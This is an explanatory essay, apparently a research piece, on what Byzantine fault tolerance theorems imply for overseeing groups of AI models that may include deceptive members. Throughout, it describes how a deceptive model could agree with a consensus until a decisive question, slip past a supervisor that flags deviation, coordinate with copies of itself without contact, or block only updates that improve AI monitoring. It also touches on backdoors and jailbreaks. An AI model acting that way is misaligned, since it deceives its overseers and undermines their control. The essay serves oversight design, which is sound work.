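# What Byzantine fault tolerance results imply for overseeing groups of AI models that may include deceptive ones

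## Why anyone would oversee several models at once, and what can be asked of them

Byzantine fault tolerance is the study of computer systems that keep working when some of their components behave arbitrarily or maliciously. Engineers have used it to build replicated databases, flight controls and blockchains. A typical theorem in the field gives the smallest number of components, n, for which some guarantee is possible when at most f of them are faulty. Researchers have recently started to ask whether such theorems could help people oversee AI models, some of which may be deceptive.

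One reason to oversee several models at once is that no current method can certify that a single advanced model is not deceptive. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, says it is "very unlikely" that it has failed to notice severe, pervasive misalignment, in which a model pursues unintended aims across most of what it does. It bases that rating on four lines of evidence, such as its experience with earlier models, but judges that none of them alone supports a rating stronger than "unlikely". It also concedes that its models may have more covert ability and recognise tests more often than it believes.

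Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's report for the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could veto its publication.

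Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. Better tests would help, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and that a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game the benchmark.

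Reading the model's output more carefully won't solve the problem either. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) gives the example of steganography, which hides a message inside innocent-looking text or pictures. A picture of a horse in a meadow can carry a credit card number, and cryptographers have proved that, for some ways of hiding it, no feasible inspection of the picture alone can distinguish it from one with no hidden message. The same is true of some security flaws planted in long programs.

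Kalai and colleagues suggest that it may be more realistic to expect some fraction of several independently developed models to be safe, without knowing which ones, than to certify any particular model. Engineers have long designed hardware to tolerate failures without knowing beforehand which machine will fail. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) recounts that the Space Shuttle flew with four computers running in step, which voted out any machine that disagreed with the others, and a fifth, independent computer as a backup.

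Simply picking the model that looks best is risky, because that model could be the malicious one. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with a case from cryptography. The American standards agency NIST adopted Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that looked at the time like the most elegant design available. Years later it emerged that the generator contained a deliberate back door for the National Security Agency.

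### The generals and the overseer

Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease named the field in 1982 with a story. Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround an enemy city, each under its own general, and the generals can communicate only by messenger. They must agree on one plan, attack or retreat, because an attack by only some divisions would be a disaster. Some generals are traitors. A traitor can send "attack" to one general and "retreat" to another, which computer scientists call equivocation, and can lie about what other generals said. The loyal generals need a procedure that brings them all to the same plan whatever the traitors do, and that stops a few traitors from making them adopt a bad one.

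A component has a Byzantine fault if it may behave in any way, including lying and coordinating with other faulty components. A deceptive model is a special case that answers as an honest model would until it judges that a wrong answer serves its aims. An honest model is one whose answers to the question at hand are correct or safe.

That definition of honesty is stricter than the everyday one, because a well-meaning model that gets a question wrong does not count as honest on that question. An ensemble of n models is usually divided into f deceptive models and h honest ones, so that n = f + h, with no separate category for a model that is merely mistaken. Anyone who applies a Byzantine theorem has to count such a model in f, because the theorem's guarantees do not cover components that give wrong answers for innocent reasons. A deceptive model that has so far given only right answers also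 counts in f, since nothing ensures that it will keep doing so.

The generals have nobody above them, but people who use AI models can usually appoint an overseer, which changes the problem a good deal. The overseer is a person, or a simple trusted program acting for that person, who receives the models' answers and decides what to do. deVadoss and Artzt allow for either a dedicated voting component that collects the outputs or modules that exchange messages and vote among themselves. When one trusted overseer receives all the answers, a lying model no longer gains anything by telling different listeners different things. The overseer can also do something no general can, which is to ask a person for the right answer instead of acting on the models' answers. Each such request is a human query. An overseer who could make unlimited human queries would not need the models, so the aim is to use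 as few as possible.

Safety means that the system never outputs anything bad, and liveness means that it eventually outputs something usable. Abstention, or giving no output, preserves safety but gives up liveness, so a system that always abstains is safe but useless.

Abstention also only works if doing nothing is harmless, which isn't true of every task. An overseer who declines to run a suspicious program loses some time, but a self-driving car at speed has no harmless way to do nothing. In an example that deVadoss and Artzt imagine, the car's modules vote on whether to brake, continue or swerve, and the car will still do something if the vote fails.

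### Three demands on an ensemble

The question "Can we trust the group?" combines three separate demands: that the members agree with one another, that the overseer learns the true answer, and that the group produces nothing unsafe. Each demand has its own threshold for how many members can be faulty.

The generals must reach agreement, and the literature on consensus often uses "safety" to mean just this. deVadoss and Artzt, for example, define it as the condition that no two non-faulty modules decide on different outputs. The usage is legitimate, since consensus protocols exist to prevent disagreement. But it is much narrower than what most people mean by AI safety, because modules that all settle on the same harmful answer still satisfy the definition.

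In deVadoss and Artzt's car example, four of five modules take an object on the road for a plastic bag, one takes it for a person, and the car drives on. The four are right in their example, but if the one were right, the protocol would run the same way, the modules would still agree, and the car would hit somebody. deVadoss and Artzt write that the system will agree on a correct outcome as long as most modules are correct. That's true, but the correctness comes from the assumption about the modules, and the protocol adds only the agreement. Without a trusted party, even agreement requires n ≥ 3f + 1 components to tolerate f faulty ones. The extra components are worthwhile when the models must each act on their own and a mismatch would itself do harm, as in a swarm of robots.

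An overseer who wants the truth doesn't need the models to reach agreement among themselves. Each model sends its answer directly to the overseer. In the classical protocol that deVadoss and Artzt adapt, the recipient waits for f + 1 matching responses, because at least one of those must come from a non-faulty component. If the overseer applies the same rule to a question with a single right answer, the deceptive models can produce at most f matching wrong answers, and the honest models will produce f + 1 matching right answers if there are that many of them. So the overseer needs h ≥ f + 1, an honest majority.

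Counting matching answers depends on the task having a single right answer. Two honest models that write the same program will write it differently, so no answer gets a majority. To make outputs comparable, deVadoss and Artzt suggest reducing them to a form such as a label or a command from a short list. This works for judging whether code is safe to run but helps less with writing the code.

The weakest demand an overseer can make is that the group release nothing unsafe, and one honest model can be enough to meet it. Kalai and colleagues describe their problem as more forgiving than the Byzantine generals', since the models don't have to agree on anything. The overseer releases an output only if enough of the models could plausibly have produced it, and otherwise abstains. With a single safe model in the group, the chance of an unsafe output stays within a chosen multiple of that model's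 own risk, but an adversary can force the system to abstain. Getting reliable answers as well requires a safe majority whose members tend to produce the same outputs. Kalai and colleagues also note that some harms, such as those that build up over many interactions, don't come from any one output, so a guarantee about single outputs doesn't cover them.

The number of deceptive members that a group of five models can tolerate depends on what is asked of the group. It can tolerate one if the models must agree among themselves with no trusted party, two if an overseer wants the right answer to a yes-or-no question, and four if the overseer asks only that nothing unsafe gets through and is willing to receive no output at all. A claim that an ensemble "tolerates" some share of bad models therefore means little unless it specifies which of these demands it refers to.

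### Two meanings of "one trusted model"

The figure of four is easy to misunderstand because "one trusted model" can mean either a model that the overseer knows is honest or an honest model in the group that the overseer can't identify.

Suppose five models review a program for hidden flaws, the program has a flaw, and four of the models are deceptive. An overseer who knows that the third model is honest can use its verdict and ignore the rest. An overseer who knows only that *some* model is honest sees four verdicts of "safe" and one of "unsafe", which is what four honest models and one saboteur would produce for a clean program. The overseer can still choose to run only programs that all five models approve. Under that rule, an unidentified honest model can stop every bad program, but it can't ensure that good ones run, because any deceptive model can block them.

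A model known to be honest is far more useful, but far harder to obtain. Someone has to certify that it is honest, which is the difficulty the ensemble was supposed to avoid. This is perhaps less of a problem for a weak model, since the argument from limited capabilities, which Jurkovic and colleagues relied on, is most convincing for such a model. But a model too weak to deceive anyone may also be too weak to judge the work of stronger ones, so it would check easier questions rather than replace the group.

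### Why treat a deceptive model as a Byzantine fault?

Engineers can make milder assumptions about how components fail. Some protocols assume that a faulty component stops. deVadoss and Artzt reject these protocols for AI because a model may produce actively misleading output. Another common assumption is that components err randomly and independently, in which case a vote corrects most of the errors. But a deceptive model errs on purpose, and it can choose to err only on the questions where a wrong answer benefits it most.

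The Byzantine assumption covers this case because it lets the adversary choose when errors occur, but many practical safeguards don't cover it. For example, deVadoss and Artzt propose a supervisor that flags or restarts any module that deviates too often from the consensus. This is a sensible way to catch a broken module, but a deceptive model would agree with the consensus as long as that suited it, and would reach the decisive question with no record of deviating.

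The assumption is also right to allow for coordination. Several copies of one deceptive model may not need any contact to coordinate. If each copy reasons in the same way from the same question, each may reach the same conclusion about when to lie and what lie to tell. Limiting contact between models, as deVadoss and Artzt recommend doing by letting them interact only through the consensus mechanism, may therefore not prevent coordination. Byzantine theorems already assume that faulty components can coordinate perfectly, so it doesn't matter how they do it.

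A protocol that withstands f components behaving in any way will also withstand f deceptive models, as long as its assumptions hold, because deception is one of the behaviours it allows for. Impossibility theorems don't carry over so easily. They show that for every protocol, some behaviour of the faulty components defeats it. Real deceptive models may lack the skill or the information to find that behaviour, so the theorems are closer to warnings than to proof that oversight will fail.

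The doubtful assumption in all these guarantees is that at most f models are deceptive. Kalai and colleagues admit that assuming some minimum number of safe models is "neither trivial nor inherently justified". We can't count the deceptive models in a group if we have no test for whether a single model is deceptive. A limit on f has to come from an argument about how models become deceptive, and in particular whether they do so independently.

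Suppose, for illustration, that each of five models has a 20% chance of being deceptive. If the chances are independent, a majority are deceptive about 6% of the time, and all five are deceptive about 3 times in 10,000. If instead a single shared cause, such as a flaw in a common training method, makes either all of them deceptive or none, both figures are 20%, and the four extra models add no protection. For this reason, deVadoss and Artzt recommend models with different designs, training data, hardware and vendors, but only measurement can show how far such variety keeps models from failing together.

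The value of f for a given ensemble also depends on the threat. Kalai and colleagues compare two attacks. In the first, an adversary plants a back door, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. To defeat the ensemble, the adversary must plant the same back door in more models than the scheme tolerates, which is hard if different companies built them. In the second, the adversary writes a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Some jailbreaks work on many models, whoever trained them. The same five models might therefore have one faulty member when the threat is a back door and five when it is a jailbreak.

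## Impossibility proofs for agreement without a trusted party

The highest of the thresholds for agreement, truth and safety is n ≥ 3f + 1, which applies to components that must agree among themselves without a trusted party. It came out of work on SIFT, a fault-tolerant aircraft computer that SRI International was developing in the late 1970s. SIFT's processors had to agree on the time, sensor readings and the results of diagnostic tests, and the design team at first assumed that simple majority voting would be enough. Pease, Shostak and Lamport proved that it was not enough in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1980). In a later note on the paper, Lamport recalled that people generally believed at the time that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor.

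Lamport, Shostak and Pease, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), reduced the task to a single order. One general, the commander, sends an order to the others, the lieutenants, and a solution must meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sent.

A group that can agree on one commander's order can have each member in turn announce an opinion as commander. Every loyal general then has the same list of opinions and can apply the same rule to it, such as a majority vote. Loyal generals and honest components only have to follow the protocol, but honest AI models also have to judge correctly.

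With unsigned messages, a protocol that meets both conditions exists if and only if n ≥ 3f + 1. The sender of an unsigned message controls everything in it, so a traitor can misreport what somebody else said. The theorem's other assumptions make agreement easier: every message arrives intact, the recipient knows who sent it, and recipients notice when an expected message doesn't come.

### Why three components can't tolerate one liar

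Take a commander and two lieutenants, A and B, and suppose that one of the three is a traitor. The proof compares three cases.

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. B is the traitor and tells A that the commander said "retreat". A must attack, because a loyal lieutenant obeys a loyal commander.
2. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to retreat. A is the traitor and tells B that the commander said "attack". B must retreat, for the same reason.
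3. The commander is the traitor and tells A to attack and B to retreat. Both lieutenants are loyal, and each truthfully reports the order to the other.

When the commander is the traitor, A receives an order to attack and a report from B of an order to retreat. A received the same messages when B was lying, so A can't tell the two cases apart and must attack. B receives an order to retreat and a report from A of an order to attack, as it did when A was lying, so B must retreat. The two loyal lieutenants obey different orders, so any protocol that copes with a lying lieutenant fails against a lying commander.

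Lamport and colleagues advise readers to be "very suspicious" of informal arguments like this one, because they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results. Pease and colleagues prove rigorously that the lieutenants could not work out the truth by talking for longer, even over infinitely many rounds. The lying commander keeps sending A whatever a loyal commander who had ordered an attack would send, and keeps sending B whatever a loyal commander who had ordered a retreat would send. A lying lieutenant imitates a loyal one who received the opposite order. Pease and colleagues define the lies in each case by what an honest component would send in another case, so the messages match in every round.

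Greater intelligence wouldn't help A, because the two situations produce identical messages and A has no other way to tell them apart. Even a highly capable honest model can therefore see through a weaker liar only if it has evidence besides the messages. A model that can run a disputed program itself has such evidence, and the proof doesn't apply to facts it can check that way. The proof does apply to anything that only the sender knows, such as what the sender told somebody else.

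The result for three generals extends to larger groups by a simulation argument. Suppose some protocol let six generals reach agreement despite two traitors. Three generals could then run that protocol by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control two of the six parts, which the protocol tolerates, so the three could reach agreement despite a traitor, which we know to be impossible. The same argument works for any n generals with f traitors where n ≤ 3f.

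Asking for less precise agreement doesn't lower the threshold either. Lamport and colleagues consider generals who need only attack within ten minutes of one another. If three generals could do this despite a traitor, the commander could use an attack time of 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant who got a time near 1:00 would attack, and one who got a time near 2:00 would retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other was also unsure. This would solve the original problem, which is impossible with three generals and one traitor, so approximate agreement must be impossible for them too. Models that have to agree on a risk score to within some margin face the same difficulty.

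### What a fourth component adds

With four generals and one traitor, a short procedure works. The commander sends an order to the three lieutenants, each lieutenant relays the order to the other two, and each then takes the majority of the three values. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant holds the true order twice and at most one false version. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they hold the same three values and reach the same result, defaulting to "retreat" if there is no majority.

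For more traitors, Lamport and colleagues repeat the relaying over f + 1 rounds. The number of messages rises steeply, with up to (n − 1)(n − 2)…(n − f − 1) in the last round alone. That is 6 messages for four generals, one of them a traitor, 120 for seven generals with two traitors, and 3,024 for ten with three.

Replicated databases usually rely on quorums instead. A decision takes effect once a fixed number of components, the quorum, have endorsed it. With n = 4 and f = 1, the quorum is three. Any two groups of three share at least 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 components, and at most one of those is faulty, so at least one is honest. An honest component won't endorse two conflicting decisions, so they can't both reach a quorum.

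If up to f of a system's n components are faulty, a system that has to keep working can't require more than n − f endorsements for a decision, because the faulty components may stay silent. Any two groups of n − f components share at least 2(n − f) − n = n − 2f members. To guarantee that the shared members include an honest one, n − 2f must be at least f + 1, which gives the general threshold n ≥ 3f + 1. With three components and one fault, two groups of two may share only the faulty component.

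*Attested Append-Only Memory* (Chun, Maniatis and colleagues, 2007) describes what can go wrong when two of four database servers are faulty. The two honest servers temporarily lose contact with each other. The faulty servers join one honest server in recording one customer's request as the first in the database's history, then join the other honest server in recording a different customer's request as the first. Each decision has three endorsements, and each customer receives a reply that looks valid.

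The threshold n ≥ 3f + 1 guarantees only that a working protocol exists. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) found that language models left to reach agreement in their own way can fail even when the threshold is met.

### Signatures and what they can't do

The three-general proof depends on B being able to forge a message from the commander. Digital signatures prevent this because only the owner can produce a signature, and anyone can check it. A lying lieutenant cannot show a signed order to retreat if the commander signed only an order to attack. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants can compare them, see that the commander is the traitor, and fall back on the same default.

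The group can agree on what one sender said despite any number of faulty components if members sign their messages and delays have a known limit. In 1983 Dolev and Strong published an algorithm that does this in f + 1 rounds, where f is the maximum number of faulty components it must tolerate, and they proved that no protocol can guarantee agreement in fewer.

The research blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains why a simpler protocol fails. Suppose the protocol has two rounds and at most one component is faulty. In the first round, the sender signs a value and sends it to everyone. In the second, everyone forwards the value and accepts it if no other value has turned up. A faulty sender can stay silent in the first round and send its value to only some components in the second, when they have no time left to forward it. Those components accept the value and the rest don't.

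In Dolev and Strong's solution, a value that arrives in round k counts only if k different components have signed it, starting with the sender. If a value arrives before the last round, its recipient has time to add a signature and forward it. A value that arrives in round f + 1 carries f + 1 signatures, so at least one of them belongs to an honest component, which must already have sent the value to everybody. All honest components therefore learn the same value, or all learn that the sender signed more than one. If they have exactly one value, they accept it, and otherwise they use a default.

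This protocol depends heavily on clocks, because a message that is valid in one round is invalid in the next. Decentralized Thoughts points out that once half or more of the components are faulty, someone who didn't take part can't verify the result. A component can't prove to an outsider when it received a message. So a person who reads the signed records the next morning can't rely on the guarantee that the components had at the time.

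A more basic limit is probably more important for groups of AI models. Agreeing on what one sender said is different from agreeing on an answer that each model has worked out for itself. In the second case, we would want the group to adopt the honest models' answer whenever they all give the same one. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) calls this condition strong unanimity. It requires an honest majority, n ≥ 2f + 1, however good the signatures are.

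To see why, suppose that two of four models call a program safe and the other two call it unsafe. If the second pair are deceptive, the first pair must settle on "safe", because every honest model gave that answer. If the first pair are deceptive, the second pair must settle on "unsafe" for the same reason. Now suppose that all four are honest but disagree. Each pair receives the same messages as when the other pair was deceptive, so one pair settles on "safe" and the other on "unsafe". Signatures don't help, because a deceptive model can sign its own wrong answer without forging anything.

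An honest majority is also sufficient when the limit on delays is known. Each model broadcasts its answer by Dolev and Strong's method, then takes the majority of the resulting list. Pease and colleagues proved that with signatures, components can agree on each other's values despite any number of faults, while Lamport's later note gives 2f + 1 as the number of processors needed to tolerate f faults. The two results may differ because Lamport's figure covers the case in which the components go on to vote.

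### What happens when messages can be late

The results so far assume that components know how long to wait for a message. Dwork and colleagues studied two weaker assumptions: that a limit on delays exists but nobody knows what it is, and that a known limit holds only after some unknown moment. Under either assumption, the threshold is again 3f + 1, even with signatures.

The smallest case has three models, P, Q and R, of which one may be faulty.

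1. R has crashed, and the other two both think a program is safe. They can't wait for R forever, so after some time they settle on "safe".
2. P has crashed, and the other two both think the program is unsafe. After some time they settle on "unsafe".
3. All three are running, but Q is deceptive and messages between P and R are slow. P thinks the program is safe, and R thinks it is unsafe. Q behaves towards P as if it agreed with P, and towards R as if it agreed with R.

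When Q is deceptive, P can't tell that R is slow rather than crashed, so P settles on "safe". R likewise can't tell that P is slow rather than crashed, so R settles on "unsafe". Q has signed conflicting statements, which would expose it if P and R compared them, but both decide before they can.

Dwork and colleagues show that, under the same timing assumptions, 2f + 1 components are enough if faulty components only crash. Tolerating faulty components that may lie therefore requires another f components.

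Dwork and colleagues reject the workaround of treating any component that misses a deadline as faulty, because a deadline that is too short could soon make every component count as faulty. The danger seems real for AI models, which can take much longer to answer hard questions than easy ones. A deadline would then exclude honest models on the questions where the group most needs them. The protocols that Dwork and colleagues propose always preserve safety, meaning that honest components never disagree, however late messages are. They give up liveness, the guarantee of reaching a decision, until delays settle down.

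Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), considered systems with no limit on message delays. They proved that no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if a single component may crash, even when no component lies and every message eventually arrives intact.

In the proof, a state of the system is undecided if either outcome is still possible. The first step is to show that at least one starting state is undecided. If every starting state had a fixed outcome, we could change the components' opinions one at a time until the outcome flipped. That would give two starting states that differ in one component's opinion but lead to different outcomes. If that component crashes before it does anything, the others can't tell the two states apart and must reach the same outcome in both, which is a contradiction.

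Fischer and colleagues then show that, whichever message is due next, some order of events delivers it and still leaves both outcomes possible. Repeating this step forever gives a run in which every message arrives but no process ever decides.

The theorem rules out only a guarantee that the protocol will finish. Fischer and colleagues mention that one can get around this by assuming something about timing or by accepting a protocol that finishes with probability 1. For overseeing AI models, this seems the least worrying of the impossibility results. The endless run requires messages to arrive in a very particular order, and a deceptive model can delay its own messages but doesn't normally control everyone else's.

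### Trusted components that prevent equivocation

If liars are so hard to tolerate because they can tell different parties different things, it might help to make that impossible. Chun and colleagues do this by attaching a small trusted log to each component. Before a component makes a statement, it must add the statement to its log, which issues a certificate such as "entry 7 is this message". Other components accept only statements with a certificate. The log has no command for replacing an entry, so a faulty component can still lie, but it has to tell everyone the same lie.

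With such logs, Chun and colleagues' database keeps both safety and liveness with n = 2f + 1. A quorum now has f + 1 members, so any two quorums share at least one. The shared member may be faulty, but the logs prevent it from endorsing two different requests for the same place in the history. In their tests, a file server using this design was only about 4% slower than one using the standard protocol without logs. They also describe a variant that keeps the old group size but fails less severely. With four servers, it works normally if one is faulty, and if two are faulty it may stop but never gives conflicting results.

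*TrInc* (Levin, Douceur and colleagues, 2009) reduces the trusted part to little more than a cryptographic key and a counter that never goes down. The device certifies at most one message for each value of the counter.

When there is no limit on delays, preventing equivocation lowers the threshold from 3f + 1 to 2f + 1 only if components also use signatures that a third party can check. Clement, Junqueira and colleagues proved this in *On the (Limited) Power of Non-Equivocation* (2012). Without such signatures, a component that never contradicts itself can still lie about what another component told it. Signatures without the trusted component also leave the threshold at 3f + 1. Chun's and Levin's papers gave the impression that preventing equivocation is enough by itself. Their systems did use such signatures, so their results stand, but the explanation was incomplete.

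Clement and colleagues also give a general method for converting any protocol that tolerates f crashes into one that tolerates f Byzantine faults. The converted protocol needs no extra components, but its messages are much longer. The recipient of each message checks that the sender's program would have produced it from the messages the sender had received. This check works for the steps of a protocol, which follow fixed rules, but not for a model's opinion about whether some code is safe, because the opinion comes from outside the protocol, which has no rule for checking it.

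The liar must also be unable to tamper with the trusted component. Chun and colleagues distinguish a well-meaning operator whose software has gone wrong from a malicious operator. A company that runs possibly deceptive models on its own servers is usually the first kind, so it might not need special hardware. The trusted component could be a simple program that records each model's output and sends every recipient the same copy, if the models can't tamper with it. If the company also trusts that program to read the answers and act on them, it has a trusted overseer and no longer needs the models to agree.

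| Assumptions | What the group can guarantee | Smallest n | n for f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsigned messages, known limit on delays | Agreement | 3f + 1 | 7 |
| Signed messages, known limit on delays | Agreement on what one sender said | Any n > f | 3 |
| Signed messages, known limit on delays | Adoption of the honest components' common answer | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| Signed messages, limit on delays unknown or not yet in force | Agreement | 3f + 1 | 7 |
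| The same, plus a trusted component that prevents equivocation | Agreement | 2f + 1 | 5 |
| No limit on delays, deterministic protocol | A decision in every case | Impossible, even with one crash | None |

None of these thresholds guarantees that the agreed answer is true. Lamport and colleagues give the example of a missile defence system with a faulty radar. Their algorithm ensures only that all the processors use the same meaningless reading. Getting a correct reading also requires several radars.

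*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes voting thresholds for AI validators that vote on changes to computer systems. In addition to the f validators that may be faulty, it allows for e validators that follow the protocol but endorse the same wrong change, so a bad change can collect up to f + e votes. With seven validators, two of them faulty, and the usual quorum of five, a bad change can pass if three honest validators make the same mistake. Raising the quorum to six would block it, but then the two faulty validators could stop every decision by staying silent.

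## How many honest models an overseer needs

When a trusted overseer sends every model the same question and reads every answer, a deceptive model gains nothing from equivocation, so the requirement of 3f + 1 components no longer applies. The overseer still has to work out which answers are right, and the number of honest models this takes depends on whether the overseer can check an answer and whether doing nothing is acceptable.

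*Replication Management using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) describes a client that sends the same request to several copies of a server. To tolerate f Byzantine copies, Schneider uses 2f + 1 copies in total and has the client wait for f + 1 matching replies. If faulty copies can only stop, f + 1 copies are enough, since any reply that arrives is correct.

Copies may need to agree with each other even when the client is trusted. Schneider's copies remember earlier requests, so their replies match only if they all process the same requests in the same order. When several clients send requests, the copies have to agree on that order. Models that answer separate questions from an overseer don't need to do this, but AI agents that edit the same code on instructions from several people have to agree on the order of those instructions, unless one trusted program sets it.

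Schneider also warns that a system with a single voter fails if the voter does. One remedy is to replicate the voter along with whatever it controls. An aircraft's wing flap, for example, could have 2f + 1 motors and move in the direction that most of them push. But if the client counts the replies itself, the voter fails only when the client does, so voting adds no new weak point. The same is true of an overseer who counts the models' answers and acts on the result, though honest models won't help if the overseer's own computer is compromised.

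### Voting on answers that the overseer can't check

Suppose an overseer asks whether a chemical plant will stay safe under a new operating plan, and has no way to test the plan first. All the overseer can do is compare the models' answers. We already know that an honest majority is enough. To see why it is also necessary, suppose that up to three of five models may be deceptive, and consider two possible worlds:

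1. The plan is safe. Models 1 and 2 are honest and answer "safe". Models 3, 4 and 5 are deceptive and answer "unsafe".
2. The plan is unsafe. Models 3, 4 and 5 are honest and answer "unsafe". Models 1 and 2 are deceptive and answer "safe".

The overseer receives the same five answers in both worlds, so any deterministic rule for reading them gives the same verdict in both, which is wrong in one. Randomizing the rule doesn't help, because it will still be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the worlds. The same argument works whenever n ≤ 2f, because we can then divide the models into two groups of at most f members and let either group be the deceptive one. Voting therefore needs h > f.

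If models rarely become deceptive and do so independently, an overseer can reasonably bet that the second world is more likely because it has fewer liars. But this bet is another form of the honest-majority assumption.

Cross-examination isn't guaranteed to solve this either, because a deceptive model can answer every follow-up question as an honest model would in the other world. *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2025) uses the same idea to prove a limit on a learner that must choose the more accurate of two predictive models with help from two advisers, one of them dishonest. The dishonest adviser follows the honest procedure, except that it pretends the worse model is the more accurate one. The learner can't refute this until it sees a data point that contradicts it.

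Such a pretence is hard to keep up in practice, because the liar has to invent a whole false world and keep it consistent through every question. A model that isn't much more capable than its questioner may slip, so cross-examination is worth trying, but the overseer can't count on it. To tell the two worlds apart reliably, the overseer needs evidence from outside the group, such as an experiment or a human query.

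A group of five models with two deceptive members exactly meets the threshold. Suppose both deceptive models lie about the plan, and each of the three honest models makes an innocent mistake 5% of the time, independently. The vote is right only if all three honest models are right, so it fails about 14% of the time. Trusting one of the five at random would fail 43% of the time, but the vote's error rate is still nearly three times that of a single honest model.

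### Requiring more approvals

An overseer has more options when doing nothing is acceptable. Suppose the overseer asks n models, f of them deceptive, whether to run a program, and runs it only if at least k approve. Suppose also that honest models approve good programs and reject bad ones. The deceptive models can get a bad program approved only if there are at least k of them, so no bad program runs as long as f ≤ k − 1. They can block a good program only if there are fewer than k honest models, so good programs run as long as f ≤ n − k.

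Those two limits always add up to n − 1. With five models, raising the number of deceptive models the overseer can tolerate safely by one lowers the number it can tolerate and still get anything done by one.

| Rule for five models | Most deceptive models at which nothing bad gets through | Most deceptive models at which good outputs still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Act on 1 approval | 0 | 4 |
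| Act on 2 approvals | 1 | 3 |
| Act on 3 approvals | 2 | 2 |
| Act on 4 approvals | 3 | 1 |
| Act only if all 5 approve | 4 | 0 |
| Accept any answer that passes a reliable check | 5 | 4 |

Requiring unanimity is safe with h = 1, but it lets a single deceptive model block every program. A deceptive model probably wouldn't do this, because it would soon attract attention, and a few human queries would show that its objections were baseless. A cleverer model would object only to the programs it had most reason to block, such as an update that improved the monitoring of AI models.

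deVadoss and Artzt suggest setting the threshold by the stakes, with unanimity for extremely sensitive actions and a majority for routine ones. This seems right when refusing is harmless. When refusing is also dangerous, no threshold protects against more than two deceptive models out of five.

### Answers that the overseer can check

The last row of the table is much better than the others because the overseer doesn't have to trust any of the models. Suppose the overseer wants a computer-checkable proof of a theorem. Four of the five models are deceptive and submit invalid proofs, and the fifth submits a valid one. The overseer runs the checker at most five times and keeps the proof that passes. If the checker is reliable, it rejects invalid proofs even when all five models are deceptive, so the honest model is needed only to supply a valid one.

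A check covers only what it tests, and Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) note in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that a formal theorem may not match the informal claim it was meant to capture. An unreliable check is also more likely to pass at least one bad answer as the number of liars grows, because each liar gets a separate chance to fool it. If a check passes each bad answer 1% of the time, independently, the chance that it passes at least one of four is about 4%.

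Many important questions can be checked in only one direction. A model can prove that a program has a flaw by supplying an input that makes the program misbehave, but it usually can't prove so simply that the program has no flaw. The overseer can still fix the main weakness of unanimity by counting an objection only if it comes with evidence that passes a check. An honest model can then get a bad program stopped by supplying that evidence, while deceptive models can't block a good program because they have no valid evidence against it. One honest model out of five is then enough for both safety and liveness, provided that it can find the flaw and the overseer can check what it finds.

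### The proposal to run 3f + 1 AI modules

In the most direct proposal to apply Byzantine fault tolerance to AI safety, deVadoss and Artzt recommend running 3f + 1 AI modules on the same input to tolerate f faults, or four modules for one fault. In the version they describe in most detail, one module acts as leader and proposes an output. The modules then exchange messages to confirm that they all received the same proposal, and they commit to it once 2f + 1 of them have confirmed. If they don't commit to the leader's proposal, they choose a new leader.

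The design works best when the modules are as diverse and isolated as deVadoss and Artzt recommend. With four such modules, a single deceptive one can't tamper with the other three or trick them into committing to different outputs, and they are less likely to share its flaw. If the three honest modules reach the right answer, the deceptive one can't override them.

Systems with no trusted party, such as robot swarms, do need all 3f + 1 modules. deVadoss and Artzt add the example of self-driving cars deciding which crosses an intersection first. A system with a voter also needs all 3f + 1 modules if an attacker might take over the voter.

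But if the system uses the dedicated voter that deVadoss and Artzt also allow for, and that voter is trustworthy, 2f + 1 modules are enough. That means three modules instead of four when f = 1, and seven instead of ten when f = 3, which matters when each module is an expensive model. DeVadoss and Artzt suggest a two-out-of-three vote for very quick decisions, though they say it may reduce fault tolerance. With a trusted voter it does not, because three modules tolerate one deceptive member, just as four do. *AI safety*, a shorter article by Artzt and deVadoss in a lawyers' magazine, describes the mechanism as a majority vote that overrides the faulty models, and a majority vote needs only 2f + 1 modules.

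An overseer who already has four models can still benefit from the fourth. If the overseer still requires three approvals, a bad output needs three deceptive models to pass, so the group is safe with two. Blocking a good output would also take two. In general, a trusted overseer who requires 2f + 1 approvals from 3f + 1 models is safe against 2f deceptive ones. The extra models add safety, which is a different benefit from the one the consensus theorem guarantees.

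deVadoss and Artzt argue that human oversight is too slow for split-second decisions, so machine redundancy has to take its place. That's a good reason not to put a person in the loop, but the overseer can be a short program that compares labels, and it would be faster than several rounds of messages between modules. It is also easier to get right. deVadoss and Artzt concede that a consensus layer can introduce bugs of its own, and that a doctor who reviews an AI diagnosis may make full Byzantine fault tolerance unnecessary.

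If nobody trusts any single machine to count the votes, four ordinary computers can run the counting program and use a consensus protocol to agree on the result. The AI models that supply the answers don't have to take part in that protocol, so there can be just three of them.

### Settling a dispute about a long computation

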